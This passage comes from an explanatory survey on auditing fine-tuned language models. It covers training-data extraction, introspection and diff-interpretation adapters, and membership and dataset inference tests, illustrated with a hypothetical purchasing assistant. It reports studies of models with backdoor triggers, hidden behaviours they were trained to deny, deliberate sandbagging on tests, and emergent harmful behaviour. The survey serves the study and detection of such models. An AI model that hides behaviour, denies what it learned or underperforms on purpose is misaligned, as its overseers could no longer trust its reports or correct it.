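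A detail that recurs in the recovered texts may still have been rare in the training data. The language model that wrote the training documents invented an expert, "Dr. Elena Rodriguez", who appeared in all five sets. In four of them, 25% to 56% of the documents named her, as did 14% to 48% of the recovered texts. In the cake set, only 0.5% of the documents named her, but 49% of the recovered texts did. Brzozowski and colleagues suspect that the published cake documents differ from those used in training, but they couldn't check. If that isn't the explanation, a name can be about a hundred times as frequent in the recovered texts as in the training data.

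### Text from chat and reward training

Work on extracting training data began with pretraining data. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues showed that language models can reproduce passages of their training text word for word. Chat models are harder to test because they answer the user instead of continuing a text, and may refuse to repeat what they have memorised. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) still extracted training data from ChatGPT.

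When a model's weights are public, an investigator can use its chat format to look for traces of its training data. Developers mark the start of each turn in a conversation with special tokens, which they usually introduce during fine-tuning. If the investigator supplies only the marker that opens the user's turn, the model generates a user message, often followed by an answer. Xu and colleagues did this in 2024 to create new training data and wondered whether some of it was copied from the original data. Anthropic includes this method among the AuditBench tools, along with asking a model to continue the word "Dear" without chat formatting.

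Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, answered Xu and colleagues' question using OLMo 2 13B, whose training data are public. They generated a million texts and found the closest match for each among the 939,000 examples used for SFT. They measured closeness with an embedding model, which represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. A score of 1 means that two texts have the same representation. After reading samples at various scores, the researchers counted a text as memorised if it scored 0.95 or higher.

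Comparing embeddings identified at least ten times as many memorised texts as comparing characters. In one case, the model reproduced an arithmetic problem from its training data with the same question and correct answer but different wrong options. The embedding score was 0.986, while the character score was 0.699, well below the usual threshold of 0.9. The embedding score seems more sensible for judging whether a model has learned a type of exercise, but it is too loose to prove that a particular document was in the data, because it can match two different documents about the same thing.

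The average score was 0.892 with the user's marker and 0.857 with only the token that starts any text. The difference is small, and both averages are high partly because almost any text will resemble something in a collection of 939,000. Scoring text from the base model as well, which was not trained on the SFT data, would show more clearly how much of the similarity comes from fine-tuning.

Barbero and colleagues also filtered the extracted texts and used about 930,000 of them to train a smaller OLMo model. On most of eight benchmarks, it did about as well as a model trained on the real data, but it was worse at following precise instructions (50% against 66%). As with the texts selected by SELECT, this shows that the extracted data can substitute for the original data in training, but doesn't show that the texts are the same.

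Models can also reproduce questions they saw during RL. Open-Reasoner-Zero is a Qwen model trained by RL on problems with known answers. Given the opening of its chat format, it reproduced some of its training questions word for word, then wrote its own reasoning and an answer. This surprised the researchers because RL rewards answers and doesn't directly train a model to write the questions. They also found that RL had made the model more likely to generate many of the questions, in some cases raising the probability from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, but they don't know why.

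We don't know whether models reproduce preference data in the same way. OLMo 2 had also trained on 378,000 preference pairs, but Barbero and colleagues compared its output only with the SFT examples. Even if the purchasing assistant reproduced a rated answer exactly, it would look just like a demonstration to the auditor, because a thumbs-up click isn't text the model could reproduce.

Some of the text may also come from earlier training. Barbero and colleagues found that OLMo 2 was more likely to have memorised an SFT example if similar texts had appeared in its pretraining data. The log-ratio provides a partial check. If the assistant writes out a supplier's brochure and the base model assigns the same text almost as high a probability, the brochure was probably in the pretraining data. A much higher probability in the changed model suggests that the later training is responsible, but the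 brochure itself may not have been in that training data. An assistant that had learned from ratings to praise the supplier would also assign its brochure a higher probability.

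## Getting the changed model to describe what it learned

An investigator can also ask the changed model what it learned. Language models sometimes answer correctly without preparation, and extra training makes them much better at it. They also confidently describe things they never learned.

### Asking without preparation

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuned models can sometimes name a behaviour they learned only from examples. They trained one model to prefer risky options, using data in which no option was described as risky, and it later described itself as risk-seeking. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments with open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025).

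| What the model learned | One of the questions | Answers judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| To choose risky gambles | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% |
| To write insecure code | Is the code you write secure or insecure? | 82% |
| To get users to say "ring" without saying it first | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72% |

An investigator would ask most of these questions only if they already suspected the answer, and a random guess between two options is right half the time. The word game is stronger evidence because some of its questions list ten words and others list none.

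Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, explain how a model can describe a behaviour that it wasn't trained to describe. They measured what an adapter adds to the activations of one layer at each token, and found that the additions lay along almost the same line everywhere, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. So the adapter did little more than add one constant vector, much like the δ that the Activation Difference Lens measures. If the base model already has a direction for risk, and uses it both to choose between gambles and to talk about risk, then adding a vector along that direction changes both its choices and how it describes itself.

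This explanation suggests that self-report should work less well for behaviour that appears only in certain situations. Wang and colleagues also trained models to take risks only after a trigger. The models did this almost perfectly on new examples, but they were worse than the original model at reporting that they had a trigger. The length of training may matter too. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), accurate reports of a learned preference emerged with sustained training, while the internal representation of the preference moved to earlier layers. The paper suggests that the preference must be represented in an early enough layer for the model's existing mechanisms for verbalising to use it. If so, the purchasing assistant could start favouring a supplier before it could report the preference.

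A model can also contain the relevant information without using it in its answers. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered the internal computation of eight open models and asked each model whether this had happened. No model did better than chance, although a simple classifier applied to the activations was right in 75% to 96% of cases. After fine-tuning on the task, a model answered almost perfectly, even for new alterations.

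### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel and colleagues train models to report on their own fine-tuning. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, has four steps:

1. Choose a question, such as "What topic were you trained on?", and thousands of possible answers.
2. For each answer, have a language model write conversations that fit it, and fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on them. This gives test models with known answers.
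3. Train one extra adapter, A, that makes every test model give its own correct answer.
4. Add A to a changed model whose training is unknown, and ask the question.

Step 3 minimises

−[log p(y₁ | q; θ0 + Δ₁ + A) + … + log p(yₙ | q; θ0 + Δₙ + A)] / n

where q is the question, and Δᵢ and yᵢ are the weight difference and correct answer for test model i. Only A changes during this training. Because q is always the same, the wording of the question can't help A tell one model from another, and it has to use Δᵢ.

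In the first test, each of 4,760 models had a hidden topic, such as the NBA, that came up only after a secret code. In the second, each of 8,860 models had learned 100 invented news stories based on one headline, and had to give the headline without ever having seen it. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B on 100 new models per test:

| Method | Hidden topic | News headline |
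|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained for this test | 4.76 | 4.22 |
| Adapter trained for the other test | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| Direct question, no adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Twenty ordinary questions were not much better than the direct question at revealing the hidden topic, with an average of 1.38. With the secret code before each question, they worked about as well as the adapter. The adapter is therefore most useful when the investigator doesn't know what triggers the behaviour. The adapter also did well on models whose trigger was an invisible character in the prompt.

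The main weakness, shown in the middle row of the table, is that an adapter trained to name topics was almost useless for naming headlines, and vice versa. Goel and colleagues blame the narrow range of their training models. They also trained adapters to report the secret codes, and these failed on all 500 attempts across five base models, which is no better than guessing three digits. They suspect that a model can recognise what it tends to say more easily than it can work out which input makes it say that. A similar adapter might name the supplier the purchasing assistant favours but not the requests for which it recommends that supplier.

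### Introspection adapters

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to larger models and more varied behaviours. The researchers built 682 models in eight categories, including odd habits, backdoors, harmful roles and hidden abilities. They trained the adapter with SFT on correct descriptions, then with DPO to discourage invented ones. To make the DPO pairs, they used the adapter to generate reports on models it had not been trained on, and a language model graded each report from 1 to 10. Some pairs matched a report that scored at least 7 with one that scored at least 2 points lower. In other pairs, the worse answer described an unrelated behaviour.

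On AuditBench, an agent using this adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of runs, versus 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter on its own gave at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, although all of them had learned to deny their behaviour. The adapter seems mainly to bring out information the model can already almost express, because adding a single constant vector to one layer of a smaller model more than doubled the rate of correct reports.

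But the adapter tends to describe behaviours from its own training set when the real behaviour is unfamiliar. Shenoy and colleagues applied a version of it to two models that deliberately underperform on tests, a behaviour called sandbagging. About 33.0% of the answers for these models described something like sandbagging, as did 15.8% of the answers for comparable models that don't sandbag. One such answer therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging.

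The mix of models used to train the adapter also affects which behaviours it tends to report. When the researchers included models with harmless behaviours, the rate of correct reports on a group of misaligned AuditBench models fell from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that the adapter had learned a bias towards reporting harmless behaviour.

An introspection adapter, too, can describe behaviour that Δ didn't add. When Shenoy and colleagues trained one on top of a model that already had a hidden behaviour, it mentioned that behaviour in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when they added the behaviour after training the adapter. An auditor should therefore check whether the original purchasing assistant also has any behaviour the current one reports.

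Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested a published introspection adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers was right. The success rate was 100% for a model that inserts French phrases into English replies. It was zero for a model that switches entirely to French after a trigger, and at least 99% of that model's answers described a behaviour it didn't have. Changing only the phrase-inserting model's fine-tuning settings cut the adapter's success rate from near-perfect to almost zero. An auditor who didn't know a model's fine-tuning settings couldn't tell which result to expect. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method reduces the share of answers describing invented behaviours from 59% to 29%, but it needs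 the fine-tuning data.

Most of these test models have one deliberately implanted behaviour. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied side effects instead. They downloaded 213 public adapters, made for many purposes, and measured whether each made its base model more or less likely to help with harmful requests. They then trained introspection adapters to report the change as safer, unchanged or riskier. Their own design takes the base model's activations and the changes made by fine-tuning as separate inputs, whereas earlier designs mix the two.

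On new Qwen3-14B adapters, direct questions gave the right answer 13% of the time, well below the 33% expected from random guessing. The new design was right 73% of the time, an ordinary introspection adapter 72%, and a simple classifier reading the model's activations 66%. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 65% of the time. When the category of harm was also new, the new design was right 56% of the time, compared with 48% for the most common answer. Self-report about unplanned changes is still only slightly more accurate than always giving the most common answer, although an introspection adapter can also write a description, which a classifier can't.

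### Recovering a document, or only its effects

Skill documents are instructions that tell an AI agent how to do a kind of task, such as reviewing code. Developers can train an adapter to replace a skill document, so that the document no longer takes up space in the prompt. In *From LoRA to Language*, Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the whole document from the adapter and the base model.

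The Executing Writer works much like Diff Interpretation Tuning. It attaches the unknown adapter to the base model, adds a second adapter trained to write skill documents, and prompts the combined model for the document. Training the second adapter required about 11,000 skill documents and a network that turns documents into adapters. A judge model compared the recovered text with a list of the original's instructions, giving full marks for each instruction recovered completely and half marks for each recovered partially.

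The results depended almost entirely on how the unknown adapter had learned the document. A recitation adapter learns to print the document. To make a behavioural adapter, the researchers had the base model answer about 240 requests with the document in its prompt, then trained the adapter to give the same answers without it. They made both kinds for 41 skills from a public benchmark. The table gives the results at rank 64.

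| | Recitation adapter | Behavioural adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Is the document's text a training target? | Yes | No |
| Prose instructions recovered | 90–93% | 1–2% |
| Benefit restored by the recovered document | 85–91% | −4% to 1% |
| Benefit restored by the adapter itself | Not reported | 47% |

Putting the original document in the base model's prompt raised its average score on 323 tasks from 55.5% to 77.0%. Behavioural adapters of rank 16 restored 58% of that improvement, so they had clearly learned something from the document, but the writer couldn't describe what they had learned.

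A document can be extracted from a recitation adapter, because the model has stored the words and only needs the right prompt to produce them, but it must be inferred from a behavioural adapter's effects. Suppose a document says, "Choose suppliers that deliver the next day, because the laboratory has little storage space." A recitation adapter has learned that sentence, while a behavioural adapter has learned only to name certain suppliers in its answers, which could equally follow from a rule about distance or a list of approved companies. If no answer mentioned storage space, the behavioural adapter contains no direct record of that reason. Different documents can produce the same answers, just as different training sets can produce the same Δ.

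The writer also scored low partly because it had been trained only on adapters from the document-to-adapter network, not on behavioural ones. In a smaller experiment, Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues trained a writer on 45 behavioural adapters. It recovered about 7% of the content of eight new documents, but it had largely memorised its training documents. Amplified sampling reproduced some of these adapters' behaviour, but the samples contained few of the rules behind it.

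If staff had pasted brochures into the purchasing assistant's chats, its training might have resembled recitation, because the brochures' text could have been a training target. Training on ratings is closer to the behavioural case, because a company's purchasing policy might have shaped every rating without appearing in any training text. So even if an auditor couldn't recover a policy document from the assistant, such a document might still have influenced it.

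### An agent that compares the two models

Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues tried a training-free approach for behavioural adapters. They gave a Claude agent access to the base and changed models. The agent could run both on the same task, find the first step at which they acted differently, and ask what each would do next. It then used these observations to write instructions of up to about 800 words. The researchers gave the instructions to the base model and measured how much of the adapter's benefit this restored.

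The main test was ALFWorld, a text-based household game with tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on a shelf. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, won 25% of 134 new games, and an adapter trained on expert play raised this to 81%. In a single session, without being told which games it had won, the agent wrote instructions that raised the base model's success to 58%. That gain is more than half of the adapter's, which could mean that the agent read the skill out of the adapter.

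To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with an adapter trained for a different task. The resulting instructions raised success to 52%, and the six-point gap is well within the variation between sessions. In another experiment, a stronger agent revised its instructions over five rounds and could see how many practice games they won. Its instructions won 65.3% of the test games with the adapter and 67.3% without any adapter. A capable agent can evidently work out how to play from the task and the results alone.

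The table shows the same comparison for several tasks. The control is an agent with the wrong adapter, except in the last row, where it is an agent with no adapter.

| Task | What the adapter had learned | Score with the right adapter | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting Docker commands | Arbitrary conventions | 0.212 | 0.000 |
| Sorting support tickets | An arbitrary rule | 0.873 | 0.645 |
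| Calculating fees | A rule of arithmetic | 0.467 | 0.394 |
| Writing in a house format | A format visible in the inputs | 0.908 | 0.893 |
| Household game, one session | Competent play | 0.581 | 0.521 |
| Household game, reward loop | Competent play | 0.653 | 0.673 |

Only the first two differences are clearly larger than chance variation. The adapter had learned to turn commands for Docker, a tool for running software, into configuration files with details such as a fixed project name. Nobody could guess these details from the task. In this case, the adapter is a useful replacement for lost data. A stronger agent scored 0.263 using only the adapter and 0.313 using examples from the adapter's training data.

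The researchers then trained adapters to follow arbitrary habits in the household game. One typed "inventory" just before its winning move, and another typed "look" after first picking something up. The agent's instructions stated the right habit in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated the wrong one. But when the base model received these instructions, it won while following the habit in only 0.5% of games for the first habit and 5.3% for the second. Even when the researchers told it the habits outright, the figures were 3% and 19%. Task scores can therefore understate what an agent has found out, and an auditor would do better to check the written description.

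### Answers that anyone could have guessed

The household game shows why a correct description isn't enough. If an agent would write the same instructions with any adapter, they aren't evidence about this particular adapter. The wrong-model control estimates how often that happens, as long as the investigator scores the unrelated model's answer against the training of the model under investigation.

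This control showed that one method in *From LoRA to Language* failed completely. Its writer, which received an encoding of the weights instead of running the adapted model, recovered 22.7% of the instructions with the right adapter and 22.5% with the wrong one. Its documents were partly correct because skill documents have a lot in common and the researchers also gave it text about the right skill. The Executing Writer recovered between 39% and 44% with the right adapter and less than 2% with the wrong one.

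Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues also express the difference per token:

gap = [log p(document | right adapter) − log p(document | wrong adapter)] / number of tokens

For the writer that ignored the adapter, the gap was about 0.001, which adds up to roughly one bit over a 1,000-token document, far less than the 13 or so bits needed to identify one of 11,000 skills. For the Executing Writer, the gap was about 3.6, or more than 5,000 bits over the same length. Part of that larger gap arises because a wrong adapter steers the writer towards another document. Compared with no adapter, the right one supplied about 2,000 bits. Investigators should test against both a wrong adapter and no adapter if they have the resources.

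A similar problem affects claims that models can examine their own workings. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model's report is evidence of introspection only if it depends on internal states in a way that can't be inferred from the input alone. They reanalysed experiments in which models seemed to predict properties of their own activations, and found that simple classifiers did as well using only the words in the prompt. They also require the model to represent its own states as states, which is much harder to prove. An auditor doesn't need this second condition, because an answer that depends reliably on Δ is useful whether or not it counts as introspection.

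The best tests of a model's description of its training use arbitrary facts. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh the features of a choice using randomly generated numbers. The models later reported the numbers accurately, though they could not have inferred them from general knowledge. If the purchasing assistant reports that it compares prices and checks delivery times, we learn very little about its training, because almost any purchasing assistant would report the same. A report that it favours one supplier with unremarkable prices is much better evidence that something in its training concerned that supplier.

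### Reports of training and reports of behaviour

Even a report that clearly comes from Δ may describe only how the model behaves now. Trained reporters learn to produce what their labels contain, and most labels describe behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues used first-person descriptions of what each model does as labels, and Yoshida and colleagues used the results of behavioural tests. Goel and colleagues did ask what topic a model was trained on, but in their first test the model also tended to bring up that topic, so an adapter could answer correctly without representing anything about past training.

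When training has unexpected effects, a model's behaviour can be a poor guide to its training data. One of the models that Kutsyk and Zieliński tested was trained only to respond to numbers with the former German names of cities, such as Danzig. It then began to bring up German nationalism in unrelated conversations. With the introspection adapter, one of its reports was "I will assume the role of a Prussian officer inspecting a parade". This gives a fair idea of the behaviour, but an investigator would be unlikely to guess from it that the training data were lists of place names.

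Shenoy and colleagues saw something similar in nine models trained to answer harmful requests written in code. The reports from their adapter often included the models' willingness to comply with harmful requests, but never the codes. They point out that the names of the codes had appeared only in users' messages, which the models had not learned to write. For the model with 52 false beliefs about reward models, the reports covered 16 of the 52 resulting habits, including one that nobody had trained directly, but never their shared aim of scoring well with reward models.

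Kutsyk and Zieliński saved a model at five points while it was learning to switch to French after a trigger, and trained a reporting adapter for each version. At the first two points, the model had hardly learned the behaviour, and at most 8% of questions produced a correct report. Once the model had mostly learned the behaviour, more than half of the questions produced one. All the versions were trained on the same dataset, so the reports reflected what the model had learned to do, not just which data it had been trained on.

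Later training can also stop a model's self-reports from revealing its earlier training. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models on wrong answers to trivia questions, which made them broadly harmful. They then trained the models on correct answers to the same questions. At each stage, they had the models rate their own harmfulness from 0 to 1 and measured it separately on the same scale.

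| | Self-rating | Measured harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong answers | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| After correct answers | 0.14 | 0.43 |

Before any of this training, the self-ratings averaged 0.04 across all dimensions. An investigator who looked only at the final self-rating might conclude that very little had happened, when the models had been through two rounds of training with opposite effects. The self-rating also fell much further than the harmfulness did, so it wasn't a reliable guide to current behaviour either.

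Suppose the auditor asks the purchasing assistant why it prefers the supplier, and it replies that users gave higher ratings to answers naming that supplier. This could be a guess, because language models are trained on a lot of text about how developers train assistants, and ratings are an obvious explanation. To test the answer, the auditor could train a second copy of the original assistant on brochures alone until it prefers the same supplier, then ask it the same question. If that copy also mentions ratings, the first assistant's explanation is not evidence about its training.

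## Testing whether a particular dataset was used

Suppose the auditor finds a folder of the supplier's brochures on a staff computer. Testing whether the purchasing assistant was trained on these brochures is easier than working out what it was trained on, because the auditor can run the exact text through both models.

### One text or many

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular example. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) trained a second model to recognise how a classifier's predictions differ between examples it trained on and examples it didn't. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) introduced a test for a whole dataset at once, as a way to catch stolen models. The owner of a private dataset tests a suspect model on some of the examples and accuses its developer only if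 the risk of a false accusation is below a fixed limit; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

They also proved, for a simple linear classifier, that a collection of training examples is much easier to detect than a single one. Each input contains some values that indicate its class and others that are noise. Training on an example adds a copy of its noise to the weights, which makes the classifier slightly more confident about that example. But the weights also contain the noise from every other example, so each copy gets harder to detect as the training set grows. With 50,000 training examples and 900 noise values in each, a test of one example is right 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. A test that averages over the whole training set is right almost every time. An auditor who holds only part of the training set would do less well.

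An example with invented numbers shows how pooling would work for the brochures. The auditor has 200 passages from the brochures and 200 comparable passages that the assistant can't have seen. For each passage, they divide the log-ratio by the number of tokens. The brochure passages average 0.03 higher than the others, and the standard deviation within each set is 0.15. The standard error of the difference is 0.15 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.015, so the test statistic is 0.03/0.015 = 2. If the assistant had not trained on the brochures, a value at least this high would occur with a probability of about 2%, which is the p-value.

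| Passages in each set | Standard error | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.015 | 2 |
| 800 | 0.0075 | 4 |

A single passage provides almost no evidence, because if the scores follow a bell curve, a passage from the training data would outscore an unseen one only 56% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the passages vary independently. If all 200 come from three brochures that repeat the same slogans, the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table.

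### What the base model adds

A passage can be probable simply because it is easy to predict. Subtracting the base model's score removes most of this effect:

| Passage | Base model, log-probability per token | Changed model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank you for your order" | −1.0 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| A centrifuge specification | −4.0 | −3.6 | 0.4 |

An auditor with only the changed model would suspect the first passage, although training raised the probability of the second one more.

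Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, measured how much having the base model helps. They fine-tuned models, mainly the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, and tried to distinguish training texts from unseen texts drawn from the same source. Tests that didn't use the base model had an AUC of only about 0.6. The best existing test that used it averaged 0.754 over eleven datasets.

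Their own method, which averaged 0.839, deals with a weakness of averaging over a whole text. A word like "cake" in the Diff Mining example, which fine-tuning makes more probable almost everywhere, can dominate the average, as in these log-ratios for two five-token passages:

| Passage | Log-ratio of each token | Average | Tokens that became more probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.16 | 5 of 5 |
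| Q | −0.1, −0.2, 3.0, −0.1, −0.2 | 0.48 | 1 of 5 |

Q has the higher average, but perhaps only because its third token is "centrifuge". P looks more like a training text, because training made all of it slightly more probable. Chen and colleagues therefore slide windows of 2 to 40 tokens along the text and count how many became more probable, ignoring by how much. They also found, surprisingly, that training texts differed most clearly from unseen ones at tokens that fine-tuning had made less probable. These tokens lost less probability in the training texts.

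Even the better test is a poor way to search for individual texts. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unseen texts, it catches 14.6% of training texts. Given 10,000 passages, 100 of them from the training data, it would flag about 15 of those 100 and 99 of the others. But even the older test would be powerful for testing a collection. If scores follow a bell curve, its AUC of 0.754 means that training texts score almost one standard deviation higher on average than unseen texts, so comparing 20 training passages with 20 unseen ones would typically give a test statistic of about 3.

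### Training passes and dataset size

Those results come from favourable conditions, because the researchers trained each model on only 10,000 texts and made three passes over them. In pretraining, a model usually sees each text about once, among an enormous number of others. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested a well-known membership test on Pythia models, using Wikipedia passages from their pretraining data and passages held out from the same collection. The AUC was close to 0.5, which is chance level. This test didn't use a base model, so the gap isn't due only to the number of passes and the size of the dataset. Repetition does seem to matter, since evidence of training was stronger for Pythia models whose training data still contained duplicates. The auditor of the purchasing assistant should therefore expect a much weaker signal if the developer trained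 on each exchange once rather than several times.

How much an adapter memorises can also depend on its settings. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Savine, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 on reports of drug side effects and found that higher-rank adapters memorised more, with diminishing returns. Adapters on the value and output matrices of the attention layers memorised more than those on the query and key matrices. An auditor can read both settings from an adapter file before deciding how far to trust a negative result.

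Maini, Jia and colleagues showed that pooling can work even for pretraining data:

1. Divide the suspect passages into two halves, A and B, and do the same with the comparison passages.
2. Calculate 52 membership scores for each passage. Some use the passage's probability, while others compare it with a misspelled copy or with another model's probability.
3. Use the A halves to find the combination of scores that best separates suspect from comparison passages. This step is necessary because no single score worked on every kind of text.
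4. Apply that combination to the B halves and test whether the averages differ.

They tested this on 20 parts of the Pile, the collection Pythia was trained on. With 1,000 passages, the p-value was below their threshold of 0.1 for every part, and about 100 were enough for more than half of them. When they compared two sets of unseen passages, the p-value never fell below the threshold, partly because of how they combined p-values from ten random splits. Their formula, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀), turns ten p-values of 0.2 into 0.89, which makes false alarms rare but weak evidence easy to miss.

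Developers may also use only part of a collection. In Chen and colleagues' data, the log-ratio averaged 0.393 per token for training texts and 0.331 for unseen ones, so an average of 0.362 for a suspect collection would suggest that about half of it was in the training data. An auditor usually doesn't know the average for training texts. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, instead estimate the share by comparing the whole distribution of scores with that of artificial unseen examples. On most of the five image generators they tested, the estimates were off by less than 10 percentage points on average. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a test that needs only a language model's written answers but may fail if the developer used less than half of the collection.

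### Detecting a date instead of a dataset

All these tests assume that the suspect and comparison texts would score alike if the model had trained on neither. Many published successes violated this assumption. A common benchmark compared Wikipedia articles from before 2023, which Pythia could have trained on, with later ones, which it couldn't. The test that Maini, Jia and colleagues examined had an AUC of about 0.7 on this benchmark. They then replaced the older articles with equally old passages that Pythia had never trained on. The AUC was still 0.7, so the test was detecting the age of the articles.

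Subtracting the base model's score doesn't solve this problem. In Chen and colleagues' data, fine-tuning raised the score of unseen texts from the same source by 0.331 per token, 84% as much as it raised the score of the training texts, so most of the gain came from learning the subject and style. If the auditor compared the supplier's brochures with brochures for office furniture, for example, the difference could be large even if the assistant had learned about laboratory equipment only from completed orders. Brochures from rival laboratory suppliers would be better, but training that favoured one supplier could still make its brochures more probable than its rivals'. The best comparison would be unpublished brochures from the same supplier, written at the same time and in the same style.

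One useful check is to train a classifier to separate the two sets from their words alone, without using either model. If it succeeds, the sets differ in ways unrelated to training. Chen and colleagues used such a classifier as a baseline, and it scored about 0.5 on the datasets for which they show full results, so their findings are unlikely to reflect a difference in subject or date.

When no comparable texts exist, an investigator can have a language model write some, but the test may then detect the difference between human and machine writing. In one experiment in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), the ordinary test gave a p-value below 0.001 both for texts the model had trained on and for texts it hadn't. The method told the two apart only after correcting for this difference. Łapacz and colleagues handle the same problem with images by passing the suspect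 images through part of the generator that made the artificial ones, so that both sets have the same flaws.

### Why the false-positive rate is unknown

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that better comparison texts can't fully solve the problem. To prove that a developer used a text, an accuser must show that the test would rarely flag that text if the developer repeated the training without it. An outsider can't measure this false positive rate, because they don't have the rest of the training data and couldn't afford to retrain a large commercial model many times anyway.

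The test's false-positive rate on other unused texts can differ from its rate for the text in question. Suppose that half of all training runs without a brochure would still produce a model that assigns it a very high probability, while every run would produce a model that assigns the comparison texts a low one. The true false-positive rate for the brochure is 50%, but an auditor who checks one model on the comparison texts will see no false positives.

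Another difficulty is that a model can learn about a published text from other documents that mention it. Maini, Jia and colleagues suggested comparing an author's published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random and could equally well have picked "Leo Osborne". A model trained on the web but not on the books would still prefer the version with "Harry Potter", because the web is full of references to him. Similarly, staff who had read the supplier's brochure might repeat its claims in their chats without pasting it in.

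The auditor of the purchasing assistant can measure false positives more easily than an author suing a large AI company, because fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat. They could fine-tune many copies of the original assistant on invented purchasing chats, without the brochures, and count how often the test still flags the brochures. This would estimate the false-positive rate the auditor needs, but its accuracy would depend on how closely the invented chats resembled the deleted ones.

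### Random markers and held-back twins

A text's owner can avoid the problem by preparing before publication. Suppose the supplier had picked one of 1,000 possible codes at random and printed it on its brochures. The auditor ranks all 1,000 codes by the probability the assistant assigns to them. If the printed code never reached the training data, the supplier's choice can't have influenced the assistant, so the chance that this code ranks in the top ten is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. In general, the false-positive rate for a rank of k or better among N codes is at most k/N. This holds even if the training run was unlucky, because an odd model is no more likely to assign a high probability to the real code than to any other. The test requires no retraining, but the code must be meaningless so that nobody has a reason to repeat it elsewhere.

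Held-back twins use the same idea for ordinary text. The supplier writes two versions of each of 20 passages, publishes one chosen by coin toss, and keeps the other private. If the assistant had no contact with the published versions, it should prefer them about half the time, with about a 0.6% chance of preferring 16 or more of the 20. The twins should differ only in details that readers wouldn't pass on, such as the order of two adjectives, to avoid the Harry Potter problem.

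Random markers are useful only if they leave a detectable trace. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) compares several kinds in a real pretraining run and reports that some were clearly easier to detect than others. The results in *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) look strong, with an AUC of 0.892 over 36,000 trials, but the trials were simulations and involved no real language model.

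Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. An owner can watermark text by slightly favouring words from a secret, randomly chosen list, and then check whether the model also favours those words. Or an investigator can get the model to reproduce a long passage from a short prompt, which is very unlikely to happen by chance because there are so many other ways to continue the prompt.

Nobody planned markers for the purchasing assistant, but the documents might contain accidental ones. If the supplier generates its quotation numbers at random, the auditor could check whether the assistant assigns higher probability to the real numbers than to other possible ones. A positive result would show that text containing those numbers had reached the training data, perhaps through a completed order instead of a brochure. Sequential numbers wouldn't work, because the assistant could have learned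 the pattern.

Even a sound test may not identify the exact document. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often flag close neighbours of training examples. An accused developer could use this weakness to challenge the evidence in court. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) shows that the tests remain unreliable even if near-copies count as members, because somebody can plant a text that is not a near-copy but still triggers a false positive. A developer may also try to refute an accusation with a forged training log, which *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) examines.

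### Estimating a share of the records

Property inference asks for an aggregate fact about the training data, such as what share of a hospital's records concern women. WARP, the gradient-matching method of Huang and colleagues, answers a similar question about subject categories. A different group, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, used only the text that models write. They fine-tuned models on 6,500 conversations between patients and doctors, in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female, and tried two main methods:

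- **Generation.** Give the model an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", let it write 2,000 conversations, and count how many of the patients are female. Another language model does the counting and leaves out unclear cases.
- **Word frequency.** Fine-tune about 40 comparison models on data with known shares of women. Train a predictor on how often these models use words such as "her" and "himself", then apply it to the model under investigation.

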